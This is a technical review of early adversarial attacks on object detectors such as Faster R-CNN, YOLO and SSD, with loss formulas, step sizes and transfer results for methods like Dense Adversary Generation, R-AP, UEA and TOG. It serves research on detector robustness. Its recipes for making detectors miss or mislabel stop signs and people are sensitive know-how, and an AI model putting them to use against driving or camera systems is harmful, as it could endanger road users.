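# Adversarial examples that fool object detectors: the early attacks and their influence on later physical attacks

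## How object detectors work and what counts as fooling one

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangular box around each one, and gives each box a label and a score. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots use detectors to find people, vehicles and signs. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output, and the alteration is called the perturbation. Researchers first studied adversarial examples on a simpler kind of model, the classifier. In 2017 and 2018 they applied the idea to detectors, first by editing stored images and then by printing patterns and fixing them to real objects, most often stop signs.

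### Gradient attacks on a classifier

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Training lowers a cost $J(x, y)$, which is high when the model gives the correct label $y$ a low probability for the image $x$. To do so, the training software computes the gradient of the cost with respect to the model's weights and changes the weights accordingly. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for every pixel value whether raising it or lowering it would increase the cost. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

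$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value changes by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 gave a simple classifier an error rate of 99.9%. On photographs, $\epsilon$ can be far smaller. One demonstration used 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an 8-bit image can store.

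Such small changes work because their effects add up across many inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the step shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the attack changes all of them in the harmful direction at once. Random noise of the same size shifts the output much less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply to them.

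One step is cheap but crude. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated it in small steps of size $\alpha$, computing a fresh gradient each time:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x'_N + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_N, y)\big)\big\}$$

Clipping keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. Kurakin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 for pixel values from 0 to 255, and their rule gives 20 steps when $\epsilon = 16$. To steer the classifier towards a particular wrong label, the attacker replaces $y$ with that label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Kurakin and colleagues chose the label to which the model gave the lowest probability, so a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Attacks on detectors also use the gradient with respect to the pixels, but they need a different loss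 function because a detector's output has a different form.

### One label against many boxes

A classifier gives one answer per image, and in most tests the object fills the frame. A camera on a car records a whole street, so the system has to find the stop sign before it can label it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) therefore argues that an attack on a road-sign classifier alone poses no particular threat. The paper also points out that detectors place their boxes around objects imprecisely. The position and size of a pattern on the sign therefore vary within the box, and the pattern has to fool the labelling step across all these variations.

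The standard measure of how well two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a true box and a predicted box are both 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, they share 6,400 pixels and cover 13,600, so the IoU is 0.47. A prediction usually needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, so the first prediction is correct and the second is an error.

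The early attacks mainly targeted two detectors. One of them, Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), works in two stages. A convolutional network first turns a photograph of, say, 1000 by 600 pixels into a coarse grid of features, roughly 60 by 40 positions. A small network then slides over this grid. At each position it starts from nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, and for each one it returns a corrected box and a score for whether the box contains any object. This produces roughly 20,000 candidate boxes, or region proposals, many of them overlapping.

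Non-maximum suppression thins out the proposals. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set IoU (0.7 at this stage), and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. About 2,000 proposals survive, and at test time the best 300 or so enter the second stage, whose design comes from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). This stage cuts out the part of the feature grid under each proposal, pools it to a fixed size, and returns a probability for every class and for "background", along with a refined box for each class. A last round of non-maximum suppression, separate for each class, removes the remaining duplicates.

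Both stages use the same features, so a perturbation that disturbs the features affects both. An attacker can lower the object scores so that no proposal on the sign survives, or leave the proposals in place and change their labels, as the Dense Adversary Generation attack did in 2017. The "background" class is a convenient target because the detector omits proposals with that label from its output.

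YOLO has no proposal stage. In the original version, introduced in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), a single network divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes for every cell in one pass. Each box has a box confidence, which is trained towards zero where there is no object and towards the IoU with the true box where there is one. Multiplying the box confidence by a class probability gives the score for that class. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) introduced the second version, YOLO v2, which predicts five boxes per cell and separate class probabilities for each box.

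The size of YOLO v2's output shows what an attacker is up against. The network shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so an input of 608 by 608 pixels gives 19 by 19 cells. With five boxes each, that is 1,805 boxes. A model for 80 classes describes every box with 85 numbers: four for position and size, one for box confidence and 80 for the classes. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to hold the stop-sign score below the detection threshold in all 1,805. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, wrote this as a cost to minimise:

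$$J_d(x, y) = \max_{s,\,b}\; P\big(s, b, y, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the detector's whole output for the image $x$, and $P$ extracts the probability of class $y$ (stop sign) for box $b$ in cell $s$. Once the highest probability falls below that of another box, the next step lowers that box's probability instead. In a single image only a few boxes are serious candidates, because YOLO v2 confines the centre of each box to its own cell, but the sign passes into other cells as the camera moves. Non-maximum suppression deletes a duplicate box only while a stronger one remains, so an attack that removes just the strongest box lets the next one through.

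Eykholt and colleagues discarded YOLO v2 boxes that scored below a threshold of 0.1, while the Faster R-CNN software they used had a default threshold of 0.8. At those thresholds, a stop sign with a score of 0.5 would count as detected by YOLO v2 but missed by Faster R-CNN. Miss rates from the two are therefore not directly comparable, and any claim that one detector resists an attack better than the other depends partly on the thresholds the experimenters chose.

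### Goals and access

A disappearance attack hides an object from the detector. Other attacks make the detector keep the box but change its label. A creation attack makes it report an object that isn't there. In the terms of the survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), disappearance is a false negative and creation is a false positive. Disappearance requires a low score in every box, while creation requires a high score in only one.

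Experimenters have to decide how to distinguish a mislabelling from a disappearance. *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on detectors that an attacker has tampered with during training, counts a mislabelling only if a box with the attacker's chosen label sufficiently overlaps the real object. It counts a disappearance only if the detector finds none of the objects in question. A simpler test that records only whether a stop-sign box appears would also count a sign as having disappeared when the detector labels it as something else, although a car's software might respond quite differently to an unexpected object than to an empty road.

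The formulas above all assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. Without this access, the attacker can compute the perturbation on another model and try it on the target. This approach is called transfer, and it is often possible because different models share many of their errors. A typical transfer test for detectors takes a pattern computed on YOLO v2 and runs Faster R-CNN on the same recording. Fooling Faster R-CNN as well is stronger evidence of a general weakness than fooling YOLO v2 alone, though it still covers only two models.

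Attacks also differ in what the attacker can change. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, separates digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical attacks, which change objects or scenes. A digital attacker can adjust every pixel, including the background, and knows exactly what the model will receive. A physical attacker controls only the surface of an object, such as a sign. The resulting pixels also depend on the printer, light, distance and angle, and the sign may appear 20 pixels across or 200. Kurakin and colleagues showed that many perturbations designed to fool a classifier still worked after being printed and photographed, but their camera faced the page almost straight on and their software cropped each picture to its exact outline. Later physical attacks accounted for more variation by using expectation over transformation, which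 optimises a perturbation for its average effect over random changes of view, size and light.

### Average precision and missed frames

Digital experiments usually report a fall in mean average precision (mAP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. To compute it for one class, the tester collects all predicted boxes of that class in a set of images and matches them to the true boxes. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU with a true box that has no match yet is high enough. The tester then lowers the score threshold step by step and records two quantities each time:

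$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all predicted boxes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct boxes}}{\text{all true boxes}}$$

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes. The score depends heavily on the IoU threshold. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark uses 0.5, while the COCO benchmark averages the result over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, according to *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018). Redmon and Farhadi report that the same YOLO v2 detections on the COCO images score 44.0 under the first rule and 21.6 under the second.

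Physical experiments usually report the share of video frames in which the detector misses the object, or its complement, the detection rate, rather than mAP. One reason is that computing mAP requires someone to draw a true box for every frame. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) tests detectors that find drones in pictures of radio signals. It reports a missed detection rate at one fixed threshold and gives the lack of box annotations as its reason.

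The two measures can diverge in either direction. If an attack halves every stop-sign score in the test set, the ranking of the boxes stays the same, so average precision doesn't change as long as the tester still counts the low-scoring boxes. But a detector with a threshold of 0.5 now reports no stop signs. Another attack might break the box around a pedestrian into several smaller ones, each with an IoU below 0.5. Every fragment then counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian as missed, so mAP falls sharply. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows images in which mAP drops almost to zero although every person still has a box.

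How often this happens depends on the detector. *BadDet+* (2026), another study of tampering during training, re-examined an earlier attack meant to make objects disappear. On Faster R-CNN, the attack cut mAP to 3.75, but the disappearance rate was only 44%. On DINO, a newer detector, mAP fell to 0.19 and the disappearance rate was 98%. A low mAP therefore did not show whether the attack had hidden most of the objects.

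A success rate that depends on an IoU rule has part of the same problem. Cao and colleagues tested an existing adversarial patch, a visible pattern confined to one region, on YOLO v3. The patch had been optimised on YOLO v2. Under the 0.5 rule, the detector missed 52% of the people. Under their stricter rule, which requires that no predicted box touch the person at all, the attack succeeded in 36% of the images, even though an image counted if just one person vanished. They prefer the stricter rule because a car would still brake for a badly placed box, which is plausible but is an assumption about software outside the detector.

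Counting missed frames also has weaknesses. The count usually leaves out false alarms, which is why *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, reports missed objects and false alarms per image separately, alongside mAP. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 200 frames from one approach are not 200 independent trials. The starting distance matters too, because Lu and colleagues found that both YOLO and Faster R-CNN detect small stop signs less accurately. A recording that begins far away therefore includes misses that the attack did not cause, and only a recording of an unaltered sign under the same conditions can separate the two. The share of missed frames also does not show when the misses occurred. A detector that misses 80 frames out of 100 may miss the first 80 and then report the sign steadily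 as the car arrives, or it may report the sign in scattered single frames that a driving system would discard as noise.

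## Dense Adversary Generation and the first large digital experiments

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, introduced the Dense Adversary Generation attack and tested it on four versions of Faster R-CNN using 4,952 photographs. They posted the paper in March 2017 and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied such attacks systematically before, although a December 2017 paper on stop signs and faces also claimed to be first. The attack works on detectors and on semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image. Xie and colleagues treated the two tasks as one problem, in which the network classifies many targets in a single image (pixels for segmentation, region proposals for detection) and the attacker must get all of them mislabelled with one perturbation.

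### One round of the attack

The attacker starts from the proposals $t_1, \dots, t_N$ that the detector computes for the unaltered image $X$, and from the true label $l_n$ of the object under each one. Every proposal also needs a wrong label $l'_n$. Xie and colleagues get these by shuffling the list of classes at random, once per image, so that no class stays in its place. If the shuffle sends "dog" to "sofa", every proposal on a dog in that image has "sofa" as its wrong label. The attack then minimises the sum of the score differences:

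$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big[f_{l_n}(X, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(X, t_n)\big]$$

Here $f_c(X, t_n)$ is the detector's raw score for class $c$ on proposal $t_n$, before the network converts the scores into probabilities. Reducing $L$ lowers the scores of the true labels and raises those of the wrong ones.

Each round begins with a check of which proposals still receive their true label. Only these, the active set $\mathcal{T}_m$, contribute to the step:

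$$r_m = \sum_{t_n \in \mathcal{T}_m} \big[\nabla_{X_m} f_{l'_n}(X_m, t_n) - \nabla_{X_m} f_{l_n}(X_m, t_n)\big], \qquad r'_m = \frac{0.5}{\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty}\, r_m$$

Here $\lVert r_m \rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value in $r_m$. After the rescaling, the pixel value with the steepest gradient changes by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the others change by proportionately less. The attacker adds $r'_m$ to the image and starts the next round. The attack ends when the detector no longer assigns any proposal on the list its true label, or after 150 rounds. The final perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

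In an example with invented numbers, an image has only three pixel values and two proposals, one on a dog and one on a person. The shuffle maps "dog" to "sofa" and "person" to "bird".

| | Proposal on the dog | Proposal on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the true label | 5.0 (dog) | 3.0 (person) |
| Score for the wrong label | 2.0 (sofa) | 2.9 (bird) |
| Lead of the true label | 3.0 | 0.1 |
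| Gradient of the wrong score minus gradient of the true score | (+0.6, −0.1, +0.1) | (+0.2, −0.3, +0.1) |
| Lead after the step | 2.66 | −0.09 |

Both proposals still have their true labels, so both count, and their gradients add up to (+0.8, −0.4, +0.2). The largest entry is 0.8, so the attacker multiplies all three by 0.5/0.8 and changes the pixel values by +0.5, −0.25 and +0.125. To a first approximation, the lead of "dog" shrinks by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.125, or about 0.34. The lead of "person" shrinks by about 0.19, which is more than it had, so that proposal's label changes to "bird". In the next round, the attacker follows the gradient for the dog alone. If a later step restores the label "person", that proposal rejoins the active set. A photograph of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values instead of three, so a single step can move the scores much further than in this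 example.

Dropping the finished proposals saves computation, and it also keeps the perturbation small, because no step goes into making a wrong label more wrong.

A proposal leaves the active set as soon as any wrong label scores highest, whether or not the shuffle chose that label. This is probably why reviewers disagree on how to classify the attack. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call it targeted because every proposal has a designated wrong label. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, call it an untargeted random attack, which fits the experiments better because Xie and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy as success. The attack also mostly causes mislabelling. The class list includes "background", but a random shuffle assigns that label to a given object class only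 about one time in twenty.

Wiyatno and colleagues also note that the attacker needs the true labels. For a stored photograph, this is easy because a person can label it by hand. The attacker can also use the detector's output on the unaltered image as the labels, as Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025) do when they have none in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*.

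### Proposals that change with the image

A detector computes its proposals from the image, so a perturbation that changes pixel values also changes the proposals, even though the pixels stay in place. Attacks on classifiers and segmentation networks do not face this difficulty. Xie and colleagues found that if they attacked only the usual proposals, the detector could produce a different set on the altered image and label those correctly. Attacking every possible box is impractical because the number of boxes grows with the square of the number of pixels.

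To fix this, they attacked many more proposals, packed closely together. While computing the perturbation, they raised the IoU threshold for non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, so that it removed only near-duplicates. This increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. If one of two identical 100-by-100-pixel boxes is shifted sideways, an IoU of 0.70 corresponds to a shift of about 18 pixels, and 0.90 to about 5. Almost any box the detector might propose on the altered image is therefore within a few pixels of one already attacked, and will probably get the same wrong label.

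Xie and colleagues then kept a proposal only if its IoU with the nearest real object exceeded 0.1 and the detector gave that object's class a score above 0.1. If several objects met both conditions, they gave the proposal the label of the one it overlapped most. They did not attack background proposals, so the method is not designed to create objects in empty parts of the picture.

The experiments support the idea that errors spread from the listed proposals to new ones, though nothing guarantees it. As Xie and colleagues raised the threshold, and with it the number of proposals under attack, the mAP of the attacked detector fell, but each image took more rounds. Relying on more proposals also ties the attack to two-stage detectors. Chow and colleagues point out that it can't be computed directly on YOLO, which has no proposals.

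### Results on PASCAL VOC

The four Faster R-CNN models differed in their training data and their backbone, the convolutional network that computes the features. Two models used ZFNet, a fairly small network, and two used the 16-layer VGG network. The training data came either from the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC benchmark or from the 2007 and 2012 editions together. Xie and colleagues tested all four models on the 4,952 test images of the 2007 edition, computing a separate perturbation for each image and each model.

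As a control, they also randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation before adding it to the image. Shuffling keeps every value, and therefore the overall size of the change, but destroys the spatial arrangement. They did this three times and averaged the results.

| Backbone and training data | mAP, unaltered | mAP, attacked | mAP, shuffled perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
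| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The shuffling control rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that detectors fail on any noise of this strength. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, found much the same with random noise on a newer detector, DETR, whose mAP on the COCO benchmark fell only from 42.1 to 39.9. Shuffling is the stricter test because it reuses the attack's own values. But it both destroys the perturbation's pattern and moves the values away from the objects they were computed for, and either change could explain why the shuffled perturbation does no harm.

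Xie and colleagues also take the table as evidence that models with more training data are more sensitive to the attack, since both models trained on two editions ended with lower scores than their counterparts, but two pairs of models are a weak basis for a general rule.

The attack rarely needed all its rounds. It took 47 rounds on average for the ZFNet model trained on the 2007 data and 41 for the corresponding VGG model, and fewer than 1% of images still had correctly labelled targets at the end. Segmentation networks resisted the attack no better than detectors. Mean IoU, the usual measure of how well predicted regions match the true ones, fell from 65.49 to 4.09 for a segmentation network with the VGG backbone.

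Two other groups re-ran the attack on Faster R-CNN and got similar results. mAP fell from 70 to 5 in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018), and from 67.37 to 3.56 in tests by Chow and colleagues. It is therefore well supported that an attacker who has the model and can edit the image file can destroy a two-stage detector's accuracy on nearly any photograph. The mAP figures don't distinguish objects the detector missed from objects it mislabelled.

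### Transfer between detectors

The results in that table come from testing each perturbation on the model it was computed on. Xie and colleagues also tested each one on the other models and on R-FCN, another two-stage detector, which used a much deeper backbone called ResNet. They computed no perturbations on R-FCN, so it represented a system the attacker has never seen.

| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | mAP, unaltered | mAP, attacked |
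|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 |
| VGG, 2007 | VGG, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 48.05 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | VGG, 2007 | 69.14 | 66.01 |
| ZFNet, 2007 | R-FCN, 101 layers | 78.06 | 75.87 |
| VGG, 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN, 101 layers | 78.06 | 72.78 |
| Sum of ZFNet and VGG, both 2007 and 2012 | R-FCN, 101 layers | 78.06 | 67.25 |

Perturbations transfer strongly between models with the same architecture, and most of this effect does not depend on shared training images. The models in the top two rows were both trained on the 2007 images, so they might have learned the same quirks. To check this, Xie and colleagues tested a ZFNet model trained only on 2012 images. Perturbations computed on the 2007 model still cut the 2012 model's mAP from 56.03 to 25.40.

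Perturbations computed on a single model have little effect on models with other architectures. The backbone appears to matter more than the task. On a set of 687 images, perturbations computed on a VGG segmentation network lowered the VGG detector's score from 68.88 to 56.33, while those computed on the ZFNet detector lowered it only to 66.63. The segmentation network has no proposals and draws no boxes, but its perturbations did more damage because it computes features in a similar way to the VGG detector.

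Adding perturbations from different models worked better. Xie and colleagues suggest that perturbations from different architectures are roughly orthogonal, meaning that one computed for ZFNet barely disturbs a VGG model and therefore doesn't interfere with the VGG perturbation. The results for the sum of the two 2007 perturbations support this. It lowered the ZFNet model's score to 3.98 and the VGG model's to 7.00, nearly as low as each model's own perturbation did. The benefit against R-FCN needs a further explanation, since neither part of the sum was computed for it. Small losses seem to accumulate. The two perturbations in the last row of the table lowered R-FCN's score by 3.4 and 5.3 points separately and by 10.8 points together. A shuffled version of the same sum lowered it by less than half a point, so the larger size of the summed perturbation can't account for the loss.

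The sum of four perturbations, two from detectors and two from segmentation networks, reduced R-FCN's accuracy the most, from 80.20 to 64.52. This test used only 110 images across 20 classes, so the exact figure is less reliable than the results on the full test set. Even if it is accurate, an attacker without the model removed only about a fifth of the detector's accuracy, compared with more than nine tenths for an attacker with the model in the white-box tests.

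Later work makes it less clear whether a shared backbone is enough for transfer. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) used a different gradient attack on driving scenes. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN with a 50-layer ResNet backbone lowered the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but lowered that of a Faster R-CNN with a transformer backbone, Swin-T, only from 31.8 to 17.0. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' results. Chow and colleagues found the opposite for SSD, a one-stage detector with the same VGG backbone as their Faster R-CNN. Dense Adversary Generation lowered the two versions of SSD only from 76.11 to 75.15 and from 79.83 to 78.38. Wei and colleagues had already measured a similarly small drop on SSD, from 68 to 64.

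Perturbation strength probably explains part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 16 levels out of 255 and ran the attack for 40 rounds, even if it succeeded earlier. Dense Adversary Generation stops working on a proposal once its label has flipped. This leaves many proposals barely misclassified, and a model with slightly different weights may classify them correctly. The attack by Wei and colleagues, which adds a term for disturbing the backbone's features, transfers better, and Chow and colleagues likewise attribute this to its larger perturbations.

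The old perturbations do some harm to recent transformer-based detectors but don't come close to disabling them. In a comparison by Jayasundara and colleagues, with baseline figures from Yahn and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation run on a substitute model with a budget of about 16 levels lowered DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 28.6 and that of a large version of DINO from 56.8 to 50.7. The detectors themselves are not robust, since Jayasundara and colleagues' own attack, computed directly on DETR, cut its mAP to 0.97 with half that budget.

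How well patches designed for physical use transfer similarly depends on the type of detector. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on roadside cameras that detect pedestrians, reports that a patch optimised on YOLO v5 succeeded 87% of the time on YOLO v2, while patches optimised on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches optimised on a transformer-based detector were an exception, succeeding on YOLO models about 74% of the time. Transfer can be strong in one direction and weak in the other, so a single test between two detectors may give a misleading picture of both.

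### Resizing, rounding and moving cameras

Xie and colleagues fed the altered pixel values directly to the detector, without printing or photographing the images. Several features of the method make it doubtful that the perturbations would still work if the images reached the detector any other way.

The perturbations made by Dense Adversary Generation were very small. Averaged over the test set, the root-mean-square change to a pixel, with its three colour values taken together, was between 0.4 and 0.7 of one level on the scale from 0 to 255. When Chow and colleagues ran the attack themselves, they measured a largest change of about 6 levels and found that about half the pixels had not changed. People can't see such perturbations, which was the aim, but saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file rounds away every change smaller than half a level, and a printer and a camera distort colours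 far more than that.

Chow and colleagues tested the effect of resizing the altered images, a much milder disturbance than printing them. They computed the perturbations for images of 600 by 600 pixels, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same images at other sizes. At 300 by 300 pixels, the attack had almost no effect: the detector scored 62.89 mAP on the attacked images and 65.33 on unaltered ones. It scored 46.58 on attacked images at 500 by 500 and 13.75 at 800 by 800. Shrinking damages the perturbation more than enlarging does because it discards fine detail. As a car approaches a sign, the sign's size in the image changes continuously, and it is small most of the time.

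The same measurements suggest that resizing can explain at most part of the failed transfer to SSD. The smaller version of SSD takes images of 300 by 300 pixels, so resizing would have removed most of the perturbation before that detector processed the image. But the version that takes 512 by 512 pixels also lost little accuracy, even though the perturbation still lowered Faster R-CNN's accuracy by about 21 points at nearly that size.

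The attack also needs the finished picture in advance, and it can alter the background as well as the object. For video, the attacker would have to repeat the whole computation on each frame. Wei and colleagues measured 9.3 seconds per image, so one second of video at 25 frames per second would take nearly four minutes. A pattern printed on a sign has to work unchanged in all 25 frames. The test images also had no traffic sign class, since the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC cover people, animals, vehicles and household objects.

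## Digital attacks on proposals, box confidence and duplicate removal

Dense Adversary Generation changes only the labels of a detector's proposals. A detector also computes features, scores how likely each box is to contain an object, places the box's edges and removes duplicate boxes. A failure at any of these steps can ruin the output. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed attacks on each step, mostly using stored images and always with access to a model's gradients.

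### The proposal stage

A two-stage detector can't label an object that no proposal covers. The same kind of proposal network also appears in many detectors and in instance segmentation models, which trace the outline of each object. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, therefore attacked this network directly. Their method, R-AP, lowers the scores of useful proposals and pushes their boxes away from the objects:

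$$L = \sum_j z_j \log s_j + \sum_j z_j\big[(\Delta x_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta y_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta w_j-\tau)^2 + (\Delta h_j-\tau)^2\big]$$

Here $s_j$ is the object score of proposal $j$, and the four $\Delta$ terms are the network's corrections to the position and size of a reference box. The indicator $z_j$ is 1 if the proposal has an IoU above 0.1 with a real object and a score above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the first sum lowers the scores, and minimising the second pushes the corrections towards a very large value, $\tau = 10^5$, so that even a high-scoring proposal ends up in the wrong place.

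The gradients of the two sums differ greatly in size. The derivative of $(\Delta x_j - 10^5)^2$ with respect to $\Delta x_j$ is about −200,000, while the derivative of $\log s_j$ is at most 2.5 for scores above 0.4. The attack rescales the combined gradient to a fixed length at each step, so almost all of the step should go into moving boxes, unless the published formula leaves out a weight. The results are therefore probably better evidence about box placement than about object scores.

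Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images and five Faster R-CNN models with different backbones. mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 59.2 to 5.1 with the VGG backbone and from 64.8 to 17.3 with a 152-layer ResNet. Random noise lowered mAP by less than one point. They also tested the perturbations computed for these models on R-FCN, where mAP fell from 60.1 to between 52.0 and 57.5 with perturbations from a single model, and to 47.0 with those from all five combined.

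They presented this as a way to attack detectors whose details the attacker doesn't know, because many detectors contain a proposal network. But these detectors share only the network's design, and the perturbation depends on the trained weights, which differ from one detector to another.

### Shared features and a trained generator

Backbones are a more widely shared target, since one-stage detectors need them too and designers often reuse the same few networks. The Faster R-CNN and SSD models that Wei and colleagues attacked both use VGG. Their method, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), combines the label loss from Dense Adversary Generation with a loss on the backbone's features:

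$$L_{\text{fea}} = \sum_m \big\lVert A_m \circ (X_m - R_m) \big\rVert_2$$

$X_m$ contains the features at layer $m$, and $R_m$ is a random set of features that stays fixed throughout training. Minimising the loss pulls the real features towards these random values. The weights $A_m$, which multiply the differences position by position, concentrate the effect on likely objects. To compute them, Wei and colleagues summed the scores of all proposals covering each pixel and divided by the number of proposals. They applied the loss to two middle layers of VGG.

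UEA also replaces the slow per-image optimisation with a generator, a network that turns a photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass. During training, a second network learns to distinguish altered photographs from originals, and the generator learns to make that distinction harder while lowering the label and feature losses. Another loss term penalises the overall size of the change. Training used 5,011 photographs and the gradients of Faster R-CNN.

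Once trained, the generator took 0.01 seconds per photograph, about a thousandth of the time that Dense Adversary Generation needed. Video frames took 0.3 seconds each. At 25 frames per second, one second of video would take 7.5 seconds to alter, which is fast enough for a recording but too slow for a live feed.

UEA was as effective as the label attack against Faster R-CNN and far more effective against SSD, whose mAP fell from 68 to 20. On videos, mAP fell from 43 to 3 for Faster R-CNN and from 50 to 6 for SSD. When Wei and colleagues removed the feature loss, the generator still fooled Faster R-CNN but had only a limited effect on SSD. The feature loss therefore improved transfer, although a shared backbone may not be the reason.

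### Box confidence

YOLO reports a box only if the box confidence is high enough, however high the class probabilities are. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) exploited this by using the detector's training loss to alter the image.

For a disappearance attack, the attacker computes the training loss as if the image contained no objects. The parts of the loss for box position and class apply only to boxes that match a real object, so they drop out. With $C_i$ as the confidence of box $i$, this leaves

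$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1 - C_i)$$

The sum covers all $S$ boxes, so the attack handles them together. It puts most weight on the most confident boxes, and one with a confidence of 0.9 contributes nine times as much to the gradient as one with 0.1. Each of the ten steps changes pixel values by about 2 levels out of 255, and the total change can't exceed about 8. Increasing this loss instead of lowering it gives a creation attack. To cause mislabelling, the attacker keeps the detector's original boxes as the target but replaces their labels.

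On PASCAL VOC, the disappearance attack lowered mAP from 83.43 to 0.31 for YOLO v3 and from 79.83 to 9.90 for the larger version of SSD. SSD has a background class instead of a separate box confidence, which may explain part of the difference.

Chow and colleagues also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that they could add to any image. It reduced YOLO v3 to 14.16 mAP but SSD only to 46.17. They call this a black-box attack because applying the pattern requires no gradients. However, they first optimised it on the victim model using 12,800 images, so an attacker still needs access to the model. A pattern that works on many images is closer to something an attacker could print, but this one covers the whole frame.

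### Transfer compared with the label attack

Chow and colleagues later compared all these attacks by running them on one Faster R-CNN model and testing the altered images on other detectors. The first column gives results for the model the attacker had access to.

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD, 300 pixels | YOLO v3, Darknet | YOLO v3, MobileNet | Largest change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
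| None | 67.37 | 76.11 | 83.43 | 71.84 | 0 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 3.56 | 75.15 | 81.21 | 70.37 | 6 |
| R-AP | 4.78 | 75.77 | 81.80 | 69.45 | 21 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 47.08 | 51.92 | 31.88 | 87 |
| TOG, all losses combined | 2.64 | 75.80 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 8 |

Attacks on proposals or box confidence in Faster R-CNN did not transfer noticeably better than attacks on labels. R-AP disrupts the proposal network, which SSD and YOLO lack, so an attacker can't compute it on them directly. *NumbOD* (2024), an attack paper, describes this reliance on particular components as a limitation of the early methods.

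UEA transferred much better, probably because its perturbations were larger rather than because of the shared VGG backbone. SSD shares that backbone but lost 29 points, fewer than the 40 lost by the MobileNet version of YOLO v3.

UEA lost its advantage in tests on DETR where the older attacks had equal budgets. In the figures that Yahn and colleagues took from an earlier paper, UEA did no more damage than the label attack, while R-AP did slightly more, lowering mAP to 24.7. However, this version of UEA apparently didn't use the fast generator, since it is listed as taking 50 rounds per image.

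UEA's result on Faster R-CNN was weaker because its generator produced images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues enlarged to 600 by 600 for the detector. When they ran the detector at 300 by 300 instead, mAP fell to 3.86, close to the original result.

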